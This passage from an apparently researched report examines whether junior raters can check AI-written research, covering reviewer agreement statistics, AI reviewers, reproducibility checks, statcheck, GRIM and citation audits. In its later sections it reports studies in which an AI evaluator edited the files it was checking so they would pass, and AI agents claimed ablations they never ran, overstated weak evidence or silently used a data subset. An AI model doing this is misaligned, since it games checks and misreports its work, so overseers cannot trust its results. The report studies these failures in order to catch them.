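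The ACL scores are also an imperfect test of whether people can judge soundness separately, because reviewers' Soundness and Excitement scores had a correlation of 0.68. Some correlation is reasonable, since few people get excited about unsound work. But in a survey after the conference, over a third of reviewers and authors thought separating the two scores was a good idea that could be carried out better. One complaint was that the wording of the scores still resembled an overall recommendation.

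### Agreement on single criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms rather than whole papers. The 2,960 criticisms came from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own peer reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three AI reviewers produced the rest. The scientists had expertise in the subfield of each paper they worked on, and they spent 469 hours on the task.

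They answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is its main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions were to answer "not correct" if there was any slight doubt.
2. If it is correct, is it significant, marginally significant or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same criticisms, which gave 908 pairs of ratings. The raters had no training or shared practice examples, so the results show roughly how well raters agree when given only a written question. Most of the raters were senior, with 23 faculty members and 9 doctoral students. The study therefore measures how well experts agree, and juniors might agree less.

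| Criticisms written by | Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Correct? | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Human reviewers | Significant? | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| AI reviewers | Correct? | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| AI reviewers | Significant? | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Raw agreement clearly supports the assumption behind the split, though significance had three possible answers and correctness had two, which makes agreement on significance harder. Kappa and AC1 are both meant to correct for chance agreement, but on human-written criticisms kappa is higher for significance and AC1 is higher for correctness. The same ratings produced a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81, which a standard set of verbal labels describes as "slight" and "almost perfect" agreement, respectively.

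### Why the same ratings give 0.12 and 0.81

It is possible to work back from the published figures to the ratings themselves. There were 568 human-written criticisms with two ratings. Both scientists called 470 of them correct, both called 11 not correct, and they split on the other 87. That gives

raw agreement = (470 + 11) / 568 = 0.847

share of all ratings that were "correct" = (2 × 470 + 87) / (2 × 568) = 0.904

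Kappa and AC1 then have the same form:

chance-corrected agreement = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. For kappa, it is the agreement between two people who answer at random but say "correct" as often as the real raters did. If both say it 90.4% of the time, they will both say "correct" or both say "not correct" in

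0.904² + 0.096² = 0.826

of cases. The scientists' 0.847 is barely higher, so

kappa = (0.847 − 0.826) / (1 − 0.826) = 0.12

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 on the idea that raters guess only when a case is hard. If almost all answers fall into one category, most cases were probably easy and there was little guessing. With two categories, the estimate of chance agreement is

2 × 0.904 × 0.096 = 0.174

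and therefore

AC1 = (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174) = 0.81

Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa drops when one answer dominates, even if raters are careful. This is a fair complaint, because so few criticisms were wrong that the scientists had little chance to show they could recognise one. But AC1 can be high when one answer dominates, even if a rater is careless. A rater who marked every criticism "correct" without reading it would agree with a scientist 90.4% of the time, more often than the scientists agreed with each other. The AC1 for that pair would be about 0.89, and kappa would be zero.

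When a junior rater's job is to find faults, how often a second rater confirms a fault is more useful to know than the 84.7% figure. When one scientist marked a human-written criticism "not correct", the other agreed only 20% of the time (22 of 109 such ratings). For AI-written criticisms, the other agreed 54% of the time (50 of 92).

Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 answer the same questions as the scientists. It matched the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% between two scientists. However, always answering "correct" would have matched a scientist about 89% of the time over all 908 criticisms.

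Chance agreement on the significance of human-written criticisms was roughly 40%, so the observed 60.2% is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is moderate, and better than the low reliabilities for whole papers might suggest.

### Does the narrow question bring the agreement?

These experts agreed on correctness about 85% of the time, while reviewers at ACL and ICLR barely agreed on soundness. The figures are on different scales and the kappa is low, so we shouldn't make too much of the contrast. Still, the study gives a good explanation of why raters would disagree more when asked about a whole paper.

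Kim and colleagues used a language model to match criticisms across different reviews of the same paper. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review, and only 43.8% concerned the same part of the paper as any of the other's criticisms. Two reviewers who score a paper's soundness are thus mostly scoring different faults. If one reviewer of the probe paper notices that test answers leaked into the training data and another doesn't, they will give it very different scores, though they may agree about the leak once someone points it out. A check such as "does any test answer appear in the training data?" removes this source of disagreement by making both raters look for the same fault.

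Raters agreed more about the correctness of AI-written criticisms (kappa 0.47) than of human-written ones (0.12). This gives some further support to the idea that precise claims are easier to verify. The AI reviewers had to make one main point per criticism and support it with quotations from the paper, its code or other literature, while human reviewers wrote as they liked and the research team divided their text into separate points afterwards. But raters may also have agreed more because the AI reviewers made more obvious mistakes.

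A much smaller study, *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), found a similar pattern. Two AI judges scored 26 answers to research questions on several criteria. They agreed most on the most concretely defined criterion and hardly at all on the most holistic one. PaperBench's judge likewise did best when it compared an output with a published number. None of these studies had the same raters judge the same papers with only the breadth of the question changed, which would settle the matter.

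Narrowing the question is probably not enough to make raters agree. The scientists rated the correctness and significance of the same criticisms, so both questions were equally narrow, yet the scientists agreed on significance only about 60% of the time. A rater can look up whether a paper reports its sample size, but has to judge how much the omission matters from knowledge of the field or from their own priorities.

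### Where the AI reviewers were right and wrong

The comparison between human and AI reviewers shows the same difference between judging facts and judging their importance. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the leading models of late 2025, which have since been replaced. Each worked as an agent with access to the paper's files, its code and web search. The scientists named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, and the study compared the AI reviewers with both.

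| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Part of that advantage comes from their instructions, which allowed at most five criticisms and asked for major problems only. Human reviewers wrote almost nine on average, including remarks on typos. The scientists could also see which reviews came from AI. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be as good as or better than the best human's in 48.6% of cases.

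About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct. But two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for criticisms from different human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together touched on 83% of the matters that human reviewers raised but made only 46% of the same criticisms, so three AI reviewers are not equivalent to three human reviewers.

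In their comments, the scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for their attention to statistics (45 comments) and next for inspecting code (28). One AI reviewer noticed that a physics paper's equations didn't make clear which version of a calculation its code had run. The scientist who rated this was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because of the time it takes.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that research teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally and aren't expected to publish it. The criticism was therefore correct but irrelevant to this paper. A junior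 rater with a good checklist could easily make the same mistake.

Raters could recognize other errors without such background. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air pollution study had ignored a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described its correction for that bias in an equation and several lines of text, so anyone who read that passage could have settled the dispute.

### When disagreement isn't a mistake

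Carole Lee argues that some disagreement between reviewers is legitimate, even when they belong to the same discipline and apply the same criteria. She draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness but can reasonably differ in how they interpret and weigh them. For example, two senior raters who both value novelty may read the probe paper correctly and still disagree about whether it is novel, because one looks for a new kind of probe while the other is satisfied that nobody had applied an old kind to deception.

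The argument also applies to method, which may help explain why reviewers agreed so little about it in the older figures. Both raters may know that the agent produced its deceptive answers by telling a model to lie, but still disagree about whether that is acceptable in a first study or ruins it, because one demands more realism than the other. Judging whether a method is sound can therefore depend on a rater's values in a way that checking whether the code runs doesn't.

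Reviewers can also agree on every criterion and still disagree on the verdict. Carole Lee (2015) points out in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* that reviewers have to convert different kinds of strengths and weaknesses into a single measure of merit. Suppose two reviewers both give the probe paper 4 out of 5 for soundness and 2 for importance. If one counts soundness three times as heavily as importance and the other weights them the other way around, their weighted averages are 3.5 and 2.5.

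Some people think high agreement on importance would be a bad sign. Rogers and colleagues say they wouldn't want it on Excitement, because a field where everyone is interested in the same thing may be stagnating. Bornmann and colleagues quote similar views about journals, where an editor may deliberately pair a generalist with a specialist. In grant review, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes low agreement mainly to the many-sided task and less to reviewer incompetence. It adds that disagreement among experts limits how closely any other rater can be expected to match them. The same limit would apply if a laboratory compared a student's judgments of importance with those of one senior researcher.

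Carole Lee's point is that low reliability can't show how much of the disagreement between reviewers is reasonable, not that all of it is. Bornmann and colleagues found that very few studies had examined reviewers' reasons. Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is avoidable. In a trial that Bornmann and colleagues describe, a small group of experts each read all the grant proposals in their area, instead of a different set of reviewers reading each one. With about four readers per proposal, the reliability of their ratings of the applicants reached 0.88, equivalent to roughly 0.63 for a single reader. Reading everything probably helped each expert apply one standard throughout, although a small group of specialists might also have shared the same preferences.

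A laboratory could find out more by having senior raters rate some papers again several months later. If two raters disagree about the probe paper but each repeats their earlier verdict, they probably hold different views about what matters, and averaging their scores would hide that. If their verdicts change even though neither the paper nor the field has changed, the disagreement is mostly noise, and a clearer question or more raters should reduce it.

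## Can students check code and reproduce results?

Most of the raters in these studies of agreement were experienced researchers. The longest record of junior raters at work comes from economics, where undergraduates check the code and data behind papers for the journals of the American Economic Association (AEA). The students work at Cornell University's LDI Replication Lab, which Lars Vilhuber set up after the AEA made him its first Data Editor in 2018. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes how the lab runs.

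The association had asked authors to post their data and code since 2004, but in several studies of such packages from economics journals, at least half did not fully reproduce the published results. Since 2019 the Lab has checked each paper between conditional and final acceptance. The authors submit their code, any data they are free to share, and a README file that explains where the data came from and how to run the code. The students then try to reproduce the results, which means getting the same numbers from the same data and code. Social scientists mostly use "replicate" for testing a claim again with new data or different methods.

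Students check a paper's files after senior economists have decided that it is worth publishing, so a failed check usually leads to a repair. A laboratory with a backlog of AI-written papers would want to run the checks first, so that its senior raters don't spend time on papers that fail.

### Recruitment and training

Applicants need some experience with a statistics program that economists use, such as Stata or MATLAB. They don't have to be good programmers, and their degree subject doesn't matter. In two recruitment rounds, the Lab chose 21 of 48 applicants for training, 16 of whom majored in economics. Pay started at $13.45 an hour in early 2022, for up to ten hours a week during term.

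Training starts with about eight hours on documenting and citing data, using the command line, recording changes to files and writing a report. Students then work through three test cases on their own, with help from an experienced student and a group discussion after each one.

- The first is an invented article with a single table. Its code needs an add-on that the authors forgot to mention, and students have to download the data themselves because the terms of use forbid redistribution.
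- The second is a real article. The code for cleaning the data is missing, as is the code for some of the figures.
- The third is a real article that uses confidential Scandinavian records. Students assess whether the authors have documented all the data, and write their report without running any code.

Training now takes about 20 hours, according to the AEA Data Editor. Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard estimate in *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates* that students pick up many of the skills they need within about five articles. This is far less preparation than a doctorate, though students who already know some statistics software have a head start. More than 90% of trainees stay for at least a semester.

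### The steps of one check

Beginners get easier cases. Otherwise, each new case goes to the next available student, who first reads the manuscript, the README and the list of files. The student checks whether the README explains how to obtain every dataset, whether the paper cites its data, and whether there is code for each table and figure. Reviewing the data is one of the longest tasks, because some papers combine several dozen sources. According to the LDI Replication Lab's manual, students should also check whether the authors have the right to publish the data and whether the files contain obvious personal information.

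The student writes up the answers in a preliminary report and may then discuss the case with senior members of the Lab. They consider whether the student has the right skills, whether the Lab can get the software, data and computing power, and whether the code will finish running in a reasonable time. Sometimes they pass the case to another student or an outside partner, but the original student usually keeps it.

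Next, the student runs the programs, following the README as closely as possible. This may mean starting one script, or running dozens of programs and doing some steps by hand. The student compares the output with the manuscript and writes a report on what worked, what didn't and what the authors should change. The Lab provides a template and a bank of standard responses. It also coaches students in writing politely to people far senior to them, but doesn't let them contact authors directly.

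A more experienced student reviews the report, and the Data Editor reviews it again before it goes to the authors. If they resubmit, the same student checks the new version where possible. The student typically has a case for 10 to 14 days.

### Supervision, output and cost

Students also discuss their open cases at two meetings a week, usually with the Data Editor present. Vilhuber and colleagues acknowledge that many of the decisions are subjective, such as when a program has been running too long or when an author's manual steps are too laborious. Students make more of these decisions themselves as they gain experience. Passing a case to someone more senior therefore depends partly on students recognising that it is beyond them. Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard treat this as a skill to teach, along with knowing when to stop following the authors' instructions.

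The Lab had verified about 2,500 manuscripts by September 2024 (Vilhuber, 2024, *Reproducibility Internships*). The AEA Data Editor later counted 2,791 manuscripts, 4,470 reports and 201 undergraduates, with about 400 articles a year, some of which receive only a cursory review. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Data Editor* page now puts the total at nearly 3,000 manuscripts. Most reports include requests for improvements, typically a fuller description of the data and small repairs to the code, and most manuscripts need only one round.

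The work is cheap. In one year the Lab received 529 requests, and 15 to 20 students were active in a given week. If each worked ten hours a week all year, a request took roughly 15 to 20 hours, or $200 to $265 in starting wages. The Data Editor doesn't have to run the code, but he still reads every report. He can spot a gap in a report, but he would have to repeat some of the work to find a problem the student missed.

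### Four questions about code

A paper can be "reproducible" and still have serious faults, so it helps to ask four separate questions. For the probe paper, they are:

1. Does the code run?
2. Does it give the reported numbers, 92% and 84%?
3. Does it do what the paper says, such as testing both classifiers on all 500 answers?
4. Is the method right, so that a high score means the probe detects deception?

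The Lab's students mainly answer the first two. They also answer part of the third when they look for missing code.

### Does the code run and give the reported numbers?

The Lab grew out of an earlier project that shows how students do without help from authors. *The Reproducibility of Economics Research* (Herbert, Kingi and colleagues, 2021), a Banque de France working paper, describes how undergraduates reran the analyses in articles from one of the association's journals between 2014 and 2018. The students had a day's training, used only the materials on the journal's website, and had about a week to solve any problem that came up.

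The students assessed 303 articles. The data were missing for 94, usually because they were confidential, and the students reported on attempts to reproduce 180 of the others. Of those 180, 18 turned out to depend on confidential or proprietary data. The students fully reproduced 68 (42%) of the remaining 162, partly reproduced 69 (43%), and failed to reproduce 25 (15%).

Only one of the 25 failures came from an error in the code. In 16 cases the programs ran but gave different numbers, and the students couldn't work out why, so code that runs is weak evidence that the results are right. The students also had to make complex changes to the code in 24 of the 68 full successes.

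The largest recent test is part of SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) sampled 600 papers from 62 journals and could get the authors' data for only 146. They assessed 145 papers, including some whose data they rebuilt from the original sources. They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and approximately reproduced if effects were within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05.

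| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original data sources only | 11.0% | 38.1% |
| All 145 papers | 52.6% | 72.1% |

The first row is the most relevant to a laboratory that can require its AI agents to submit data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reproduced a similar share, more than 85%, of the claims in 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code.

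It is less clear how much journals' own checks help. Miske and colleagues precisely reproduced 65% of the papers they tried from journals that ran such checks, about 71% from journals that only required sharing, and 40% from journals with neither policy. But only two of the 62 journals ran checks by 2018, and the Cornell Lab had not yet started checking papers before publication, so we can learn little about student checkers from these figures.

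### How often do checkers miss a problem or disagree?

No study appears to have measured how often student checkers miss a fault. The Lab could measure this by counting how many trainees notice each of the known faults in its training cases. Vilhuber and colleagues say that the time students take isn't a useful measure because papers differ too much in difficulty, but this wouldn't matter if every student checked the same case.

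Herbert and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. The first assessment missed 18 of the 98 articles that relied on confidential or proprietary data, though they partly blame the journal's website for not making this clear. More worryingly, students attempted 36 articles more than once and reached the same verdict on only 15 of them (42%). Two people assigning the three verdicts at random, in the proportions found for the 162 articles, would agree on 38%. The comparison is rough, because some articles had more than two attempts and the proportions count only the best attempt at each article, but it suggests that one student's verdict is not very reliable.

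Counting the best attempt makes sense when testing whether a package can produce the published numbers, since one success shows that it can. But a laboratory should not treat a single student's failure as evidence against a paper, and should have a second student try before rejecting it.

Part of the disagreement probably came from the categories. Students had to decide whether differences were "negligible", which Herbert and colleagues admit was partly subjective. SCORE's numerical limits left less room for opinion. About a third of the claims that more than one SCORE team tried to reproduce (21 of 62) ended in different categories. However, those teams were researchers, and some worked from different materials.

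Even experienced researchers make mistakes when reproducing results. *The reliability of replications* (2025) describes an experiment in which 85 research teams tried to reproduce the same study. A random half received the original code, and the rest received only a description of the method and results. With the code, 95.7% of results had the same sign as the original and fell on the same side of the significance threshold, compared with 89.3% without it. Results matched the original to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time with the code and 48.1% without it. The causes of the mismatches included errors and differences in procedure.

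Grading somebody else's attempt is also difficult. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) had AI agents replicate claims from 39 papers that human SCORE teams had already tested with new data. The grader decides, checkpoint by checkpoint, whether the agent planned the study properly, ran it and interpreted the output correctly. Three people with research experience graded 128 checkpoints, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.591. That is well above the 0.318 for soundness at ACL 2023, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. It is also far below what one would expect if graders only had to look things up. For execution checkpoints, they check whether something happened, but for many of the others they have to judge how closely an agent's plan or conclusion matches a human team's.

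Code can run successfully and still lead to the wrong conclusion, as one of the agents' errors shows. An agent translated an analysis into another programming language, and the new program crashed because it had never loaded the data. The agent fixed the crash by loading the wrong file, which had a similar name and was in the same folder. The program then ran normally but led to the wrong conclusion about the claim. The two strongest models in the test, both from 2025, scored about 95 out of 100 for execution but reached the human team's conclusion on only 26 and 30 of the 39 papers.

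### Does the code do what the paper says?

An AI-written research report may not describe the experiment that the code ran. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) found an agent that reported ablation studies, which remove part of a system to see what changes, although its code showed it hadn't run them.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, looked for such problems in 30 research projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. All were in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour), which is close to the subject of the probe paper. The AI evaluator MechEvalAgent worked through yes-or-no checklists. It ran each project's code and tried to reproduce the results without seeing the report. Three of the researchers used the same checklists, one person per project, and took 2.2 hours on average.

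Three cases show what they found:

- An agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" its account of which parts of a model perform a task. According to its own code, those parts retained −4.2% of the model's performance.
- An agent reported a correlation of 0.66, while the evaluator got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't mentioned it. The human checker found no problem.
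- An agent credited one part of a model with an effect of +0.13 on a whole task, but the figure came from a single translation exercise. Only the human checker noticed.

A student who reran the code in the second case would have got 0.66 again and passed the paper. The evaluator found the discrepancy by following the stated method and using all the examples. If the probe paper's code tested only the first 100 answers, rerunning it would also give 92%, and the paper's figure of 500 would still be wrong.

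Writing new code from the paper's description can expose this kind of error, but it also introduces the checker's own choices and mistakes, which is probably why teams without the original code matched the second decimal much less often. A sensible procedure is to rerun the original code first, then write new code for the most important result and read the original closely if the results differ. In the second case, a single line of code explained the difference.

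The human checkers in the same study found 87 failures. The AI evaluator found 67 of these and 51 others, so the people missed 51 of the 138 known failures, or 37%. This is a rough estimate. The true rate could be lower, because some of the 51 reflect different readings of the checklist, or higher, because both may have missed other failures. These checkers were specialists, so students might miss more.

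People also raised false alarms. One criticised an agent for switching models without justification, but the code switched only after the first model failed to load. In early runs, the AI evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so they would pass, although it had been told not to, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

Running the code made a large difference, as in PaperBench. The full evaluator agreed with the human checkers more than 80% of the time, while versions that saw only the report or couldn't run the code agreed with them about 45% of the time on average.

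### Is the method right?

Reproducing a result can't show that the method behind it is sound. Miske and colleagues note that a precisely reported result can still be wrong because the design is flawed, the data contain errors or the researchers reported only their most favourable analysis. Another part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims again, mostly with new data, and 151 of them (55.1%) produced a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The samples differ, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the reproduction rates, but many published claims evidently fail to replicate, and rerunning the code doesn't test for this.

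A student can help with some questions about method, such as whether test answers leaked into the probe's training data. A senior rater should decide whether answers from a model that was told to lie are a fair test of deception.

Working code also makes a senior rater's doubts easier to test. Vilhuber and colleagues accept that a package can be "reproducible, but wrong", but argue that such errors are easier to find in a complete package. A senior rater who suspects that the probe only detects longer answers could ask the student to rerun the test on answers of equal length.

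## Can junior raters check statistics and citations?

A student can check many statistics and citations with only the paper, a calculator and a library, although rerunning an analysis requires the authors' code and data. Two mechanical checks, statcheck and GRIM, test whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other.

### Recomputing p-values with statcheck

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Papers usually report it with a test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what one would expect without an effect, and degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size. Anyone can recompute the p-value from these two numbers.

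Statcheck is a free program that checks reported p-values automatically. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe how it works in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The program converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", where 28 is the degrees of freedom and 2.0 the test statistic. It then recalculates the p-value and compares it with the reported one. A statistic of exactly 2.0 gives 0.055, but statcheck accepts the result because 2.0 could be rounded from a value close to 2.05, which gives just under 0.05. If the article had reported a statistic of 1.5 with the same p-value, the recalculated value would be about 0.14. Statcheck would mark this as a "gross inconsistency", an error that moves the result across the usual 0.05 threshold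 for significance.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles, and it could read results in 16,695 of them. Half of those 16,695 articles contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found higher rates in articles from six journals, with at least one inconsistency in 63% and a gross inconsistency in 20.5%. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one inconsistency in 39% of 173 articles. Most of the errors are small, and many come from copying mistakes or from writing "<" instead of "=".

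Nuijten and colleagues measured Statcheck's accuracy by comparing it with researchers who had checked 49 articles by hand. Statcheck read only 67.5% of the results the researchers had found, mostly because it skips tables and results with an extra number in the middle. The reliability between the program and the researchers was 0.76 for inconsistencies and 0.89 for gross inconsistencies.

### The dispute over false alarms

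The main dispute concerns corrected p-values. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false positive even if no effect is real, and one way to allow for this is to raise the p-values. Other corrections apply when the data violate a test's assumptions. Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) explains that psychologists who make such a correction usually report the original degrees of freedom with the corrected p-value, so the numbers don't match even though nothing is wrong. In one of Schmidt's own papers, statcheck found 4 real mistakes and raised 14 false alarms. In another, it found 1 mistake and raised 16 false alarms. Statcheck also passes a paper that leaves out a necessary correction, because the reported numbers match.

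Nuijten and colleagues had thought statistical corrections were too rare to matter, since only 0.3% of the articles in their sample contained the word "Bonferroni", a common correction. Schmidt found the word in 7.6% of the about 800 papers in his own collection. In their follow-up study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the developers conceded that corrections are more common than they had estimated, but concluded that corrections don't explain the high error rates in psychology.

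The follow-up also puts statcheck's sensitivity, the share of real inconsistencies it catches, at 85.3% to 100%, depending on the settings. Schmidt's recount of the data gives 52%. The gap seems to come from the 435 results, out of 1,120, that statcheck couldn't read. Among the other 685, it caught 29 of the 34 real inconsistencies, or 85.3%. Schmidt also counts the errors that probably lay among the unread results, which raises the estimated total to 56 and lowers the share caught to 52%. Both figures are defensible, but the lower one is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a whole paper is free of such errors.

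Nineteen of the 48 flags in those data were false alarms, so somebody has to check each one. Checking a flag takes a course in statistics and a careful reading of the methods section, but hardly any knowledge of the field. In the study of experimental philosophy, one article reported a chi-square statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .002, but statcheck calculated a p-value of 1. The researchers could only guess at what had gone wrong and excluded the article. A student might notice that 9.8 with one degree of freedom gives the reported .002, so 120 was probably the sample size.

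Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, objects that statcheck misses any result that departs even slightly from APA style, such as by using a semicolon instead of a comma. It also misreads many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square. Böschen concludes that nobody should use it to look for errors. That conclusion seems too strong for journals that enforce APA style. The psychology publisher PsychOpen (2017) runs statcheck on every accepted research article and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

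The objection matters more outside psychology, where few journals follow APA style. Statcheck would probably find no results it could check in the probe paper. A laboratory that keeps its agents' output can do better by recomputing each test from the stored data. This is worth doing because reported numbers contradicted the records in most of the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues studied.

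### Testing means with GRIM

GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", needs only a mean and the number of answers behind it. If 19 people each answer a question with a whole number, the sum of their answers is a whole number too, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/19. To test a reported mean of 3.45, a rater multiplies it by 19, which gives 65.55, and tries the whole numbers on either side:

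65/19 = 3.42 and 66/19 = 3.47

No set of 19 whole-number answers has a mean of 3.45.

GRIM works best on small samples. A mean with two decimals can end in 100 ways, from .00 to .99, and 19 answers can produce only 19 of those endings. If a wrong mean had a random ending, the test would catch it about 81% of the time. With 50 answers it would catch 50% of wrong means, and with 100 or more it would catch none, because every ending is possible. Averaging several questions also weakens the test. If each of the 19 people answered three questions, 57 endings would be possible.

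*The GRIM Test* reports results for 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. The technique could test means in only 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained more than one. An impossible mean is strong evidence of an error, but the mean itself may be correct. For example, a mean of 3.45 would be possible if 20 people had answered instead of 19, since 69/20 is 3.45. Before reporting an error, a rater should find out how many people answered that particular question, whether the authors averaged several questions and whether people could give half points. The methods section usually contains this information, and a rater can use it without knowing anything about the topic.

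GRIM also works on percentages such as a classifier's accuracy, because accuracy is the mean of a list of ones and zeros. On 500 test answers, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so the probe paper couldn't truthfully report 92.3%. The accuracies in Table 2 pass, since 92% is 460 correct answers and 84% is 420, but any whole percentage would pass with 500 answers.

### What consistent numbers leave open

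Table 2 also contains enough information to confirm the probe paper's p-value. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same material, uses only the answers that exactly one of them got right. If b is the number that only the probe got right and c the number that only the text-based classifier got right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

The probe made 40 mistakes and the other classifier made 80, so b − c is 40 and b + c can't exceed 120. The statistic is therefore at least 1,600/120, or 13.3, and the p-value is at most about 0.0003. The reported "below 0.001" is correct however the mistakes overlap.

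McNemar's test may still be the wrong test, because it assumes that the 500 answers are independent. If the agent had asked 50 questions ten times each and got nearly the same answer every time, the effective sample size would be closer to 50 than to 500, and the statistic could be as low as 16/12 (p-value about 0.25). A student who has learned to ask where the rows of a dataset came from can catch this. Designs that textbooks don't cover should go to a statistician, who may need to know very little about deception.

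A correct test can also mislead if the authors ran many comparisons and reported only the best. Nuijten and colleagues point out that readers can find a misreported p-value in an article's text, but can't find many other questionable practices that way, such as leaving out some experimental conditions. A junior rater can count the runs in the logs, but needs some experience with similar experiments to tell real attempts from runs that only tested whether the code worked.

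Judging whether the sample supports the claim requires the most knowledge of the field. The p-value applies only to answers like the 500 in the test. If all of them came from one model, a larger sample from that model would lower the p-value without showing that the probe works on any other model. A student can record which models, topics and instructions the agent used, so that a senior rater can decide in a few minutes how far the result is likely to generalise.

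### Does the cited work exist?

Checking a citation means asking whether the source exists, whether it says what the paper attributes to it, and whether that is enough to support the claim. The first question used to be a formality, but it is now important because language models can invent references that look real. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

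Several audits of computer science papers have produced very different results. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched 56,381 papers from eight artificial intelligence and security conferences. The share with at least one invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. "Invalid" here includes real works cited with badly wrong details, which made up 136 of the 739 cases. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 affected papers among 17,842 from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, or 1.7%. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes an investigation that reported invented material in 60 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. That rate isn't directly comparable with the other two because only this investigation looked at submissions, many of which the conference would reject.

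A search method can also create errors that look like invented references. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. He withdrew the figure in November. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that his software had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces had joined identifiers to the text after them and fragments of tables had looked like citations. When he used the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations he had originally called phantoms. They were spread over 4 of the 50 surveys, so 8% of the papers were affected. The rate per paper can be much higher than the rate per reference because surveys have long reference lists.

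A person therefore has to check what an automatic search flags. In Xu and colleagues' study, 16 people took about a month to sort the 2,530 citations their program flagged, and 1,301 of those were valid. In İlter's audit, software confirmed 93% of the references and left 326 for manual review. At that rate, a student would have to check one or two of the probe paper's forty references. Simply asking a language model whether a reference is real worked badly in Xu and colleagues' test. The 13 models averaged 38% accuracy on a task with two possible answers, although their search tools may not have been fully active.

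The student needs to compare the whole entry with the record, because nine of İlter's fabrications mixed real and invented details. One had the correct identifier for a real paper, *Self-Refine*, but the author list was invented and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title. A rater who only clicked the link would have approved it. Other suspicious references are honest mistakes. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper, *AugMix*, in 16 articles, and identified a website's "cite" button as the likely source.

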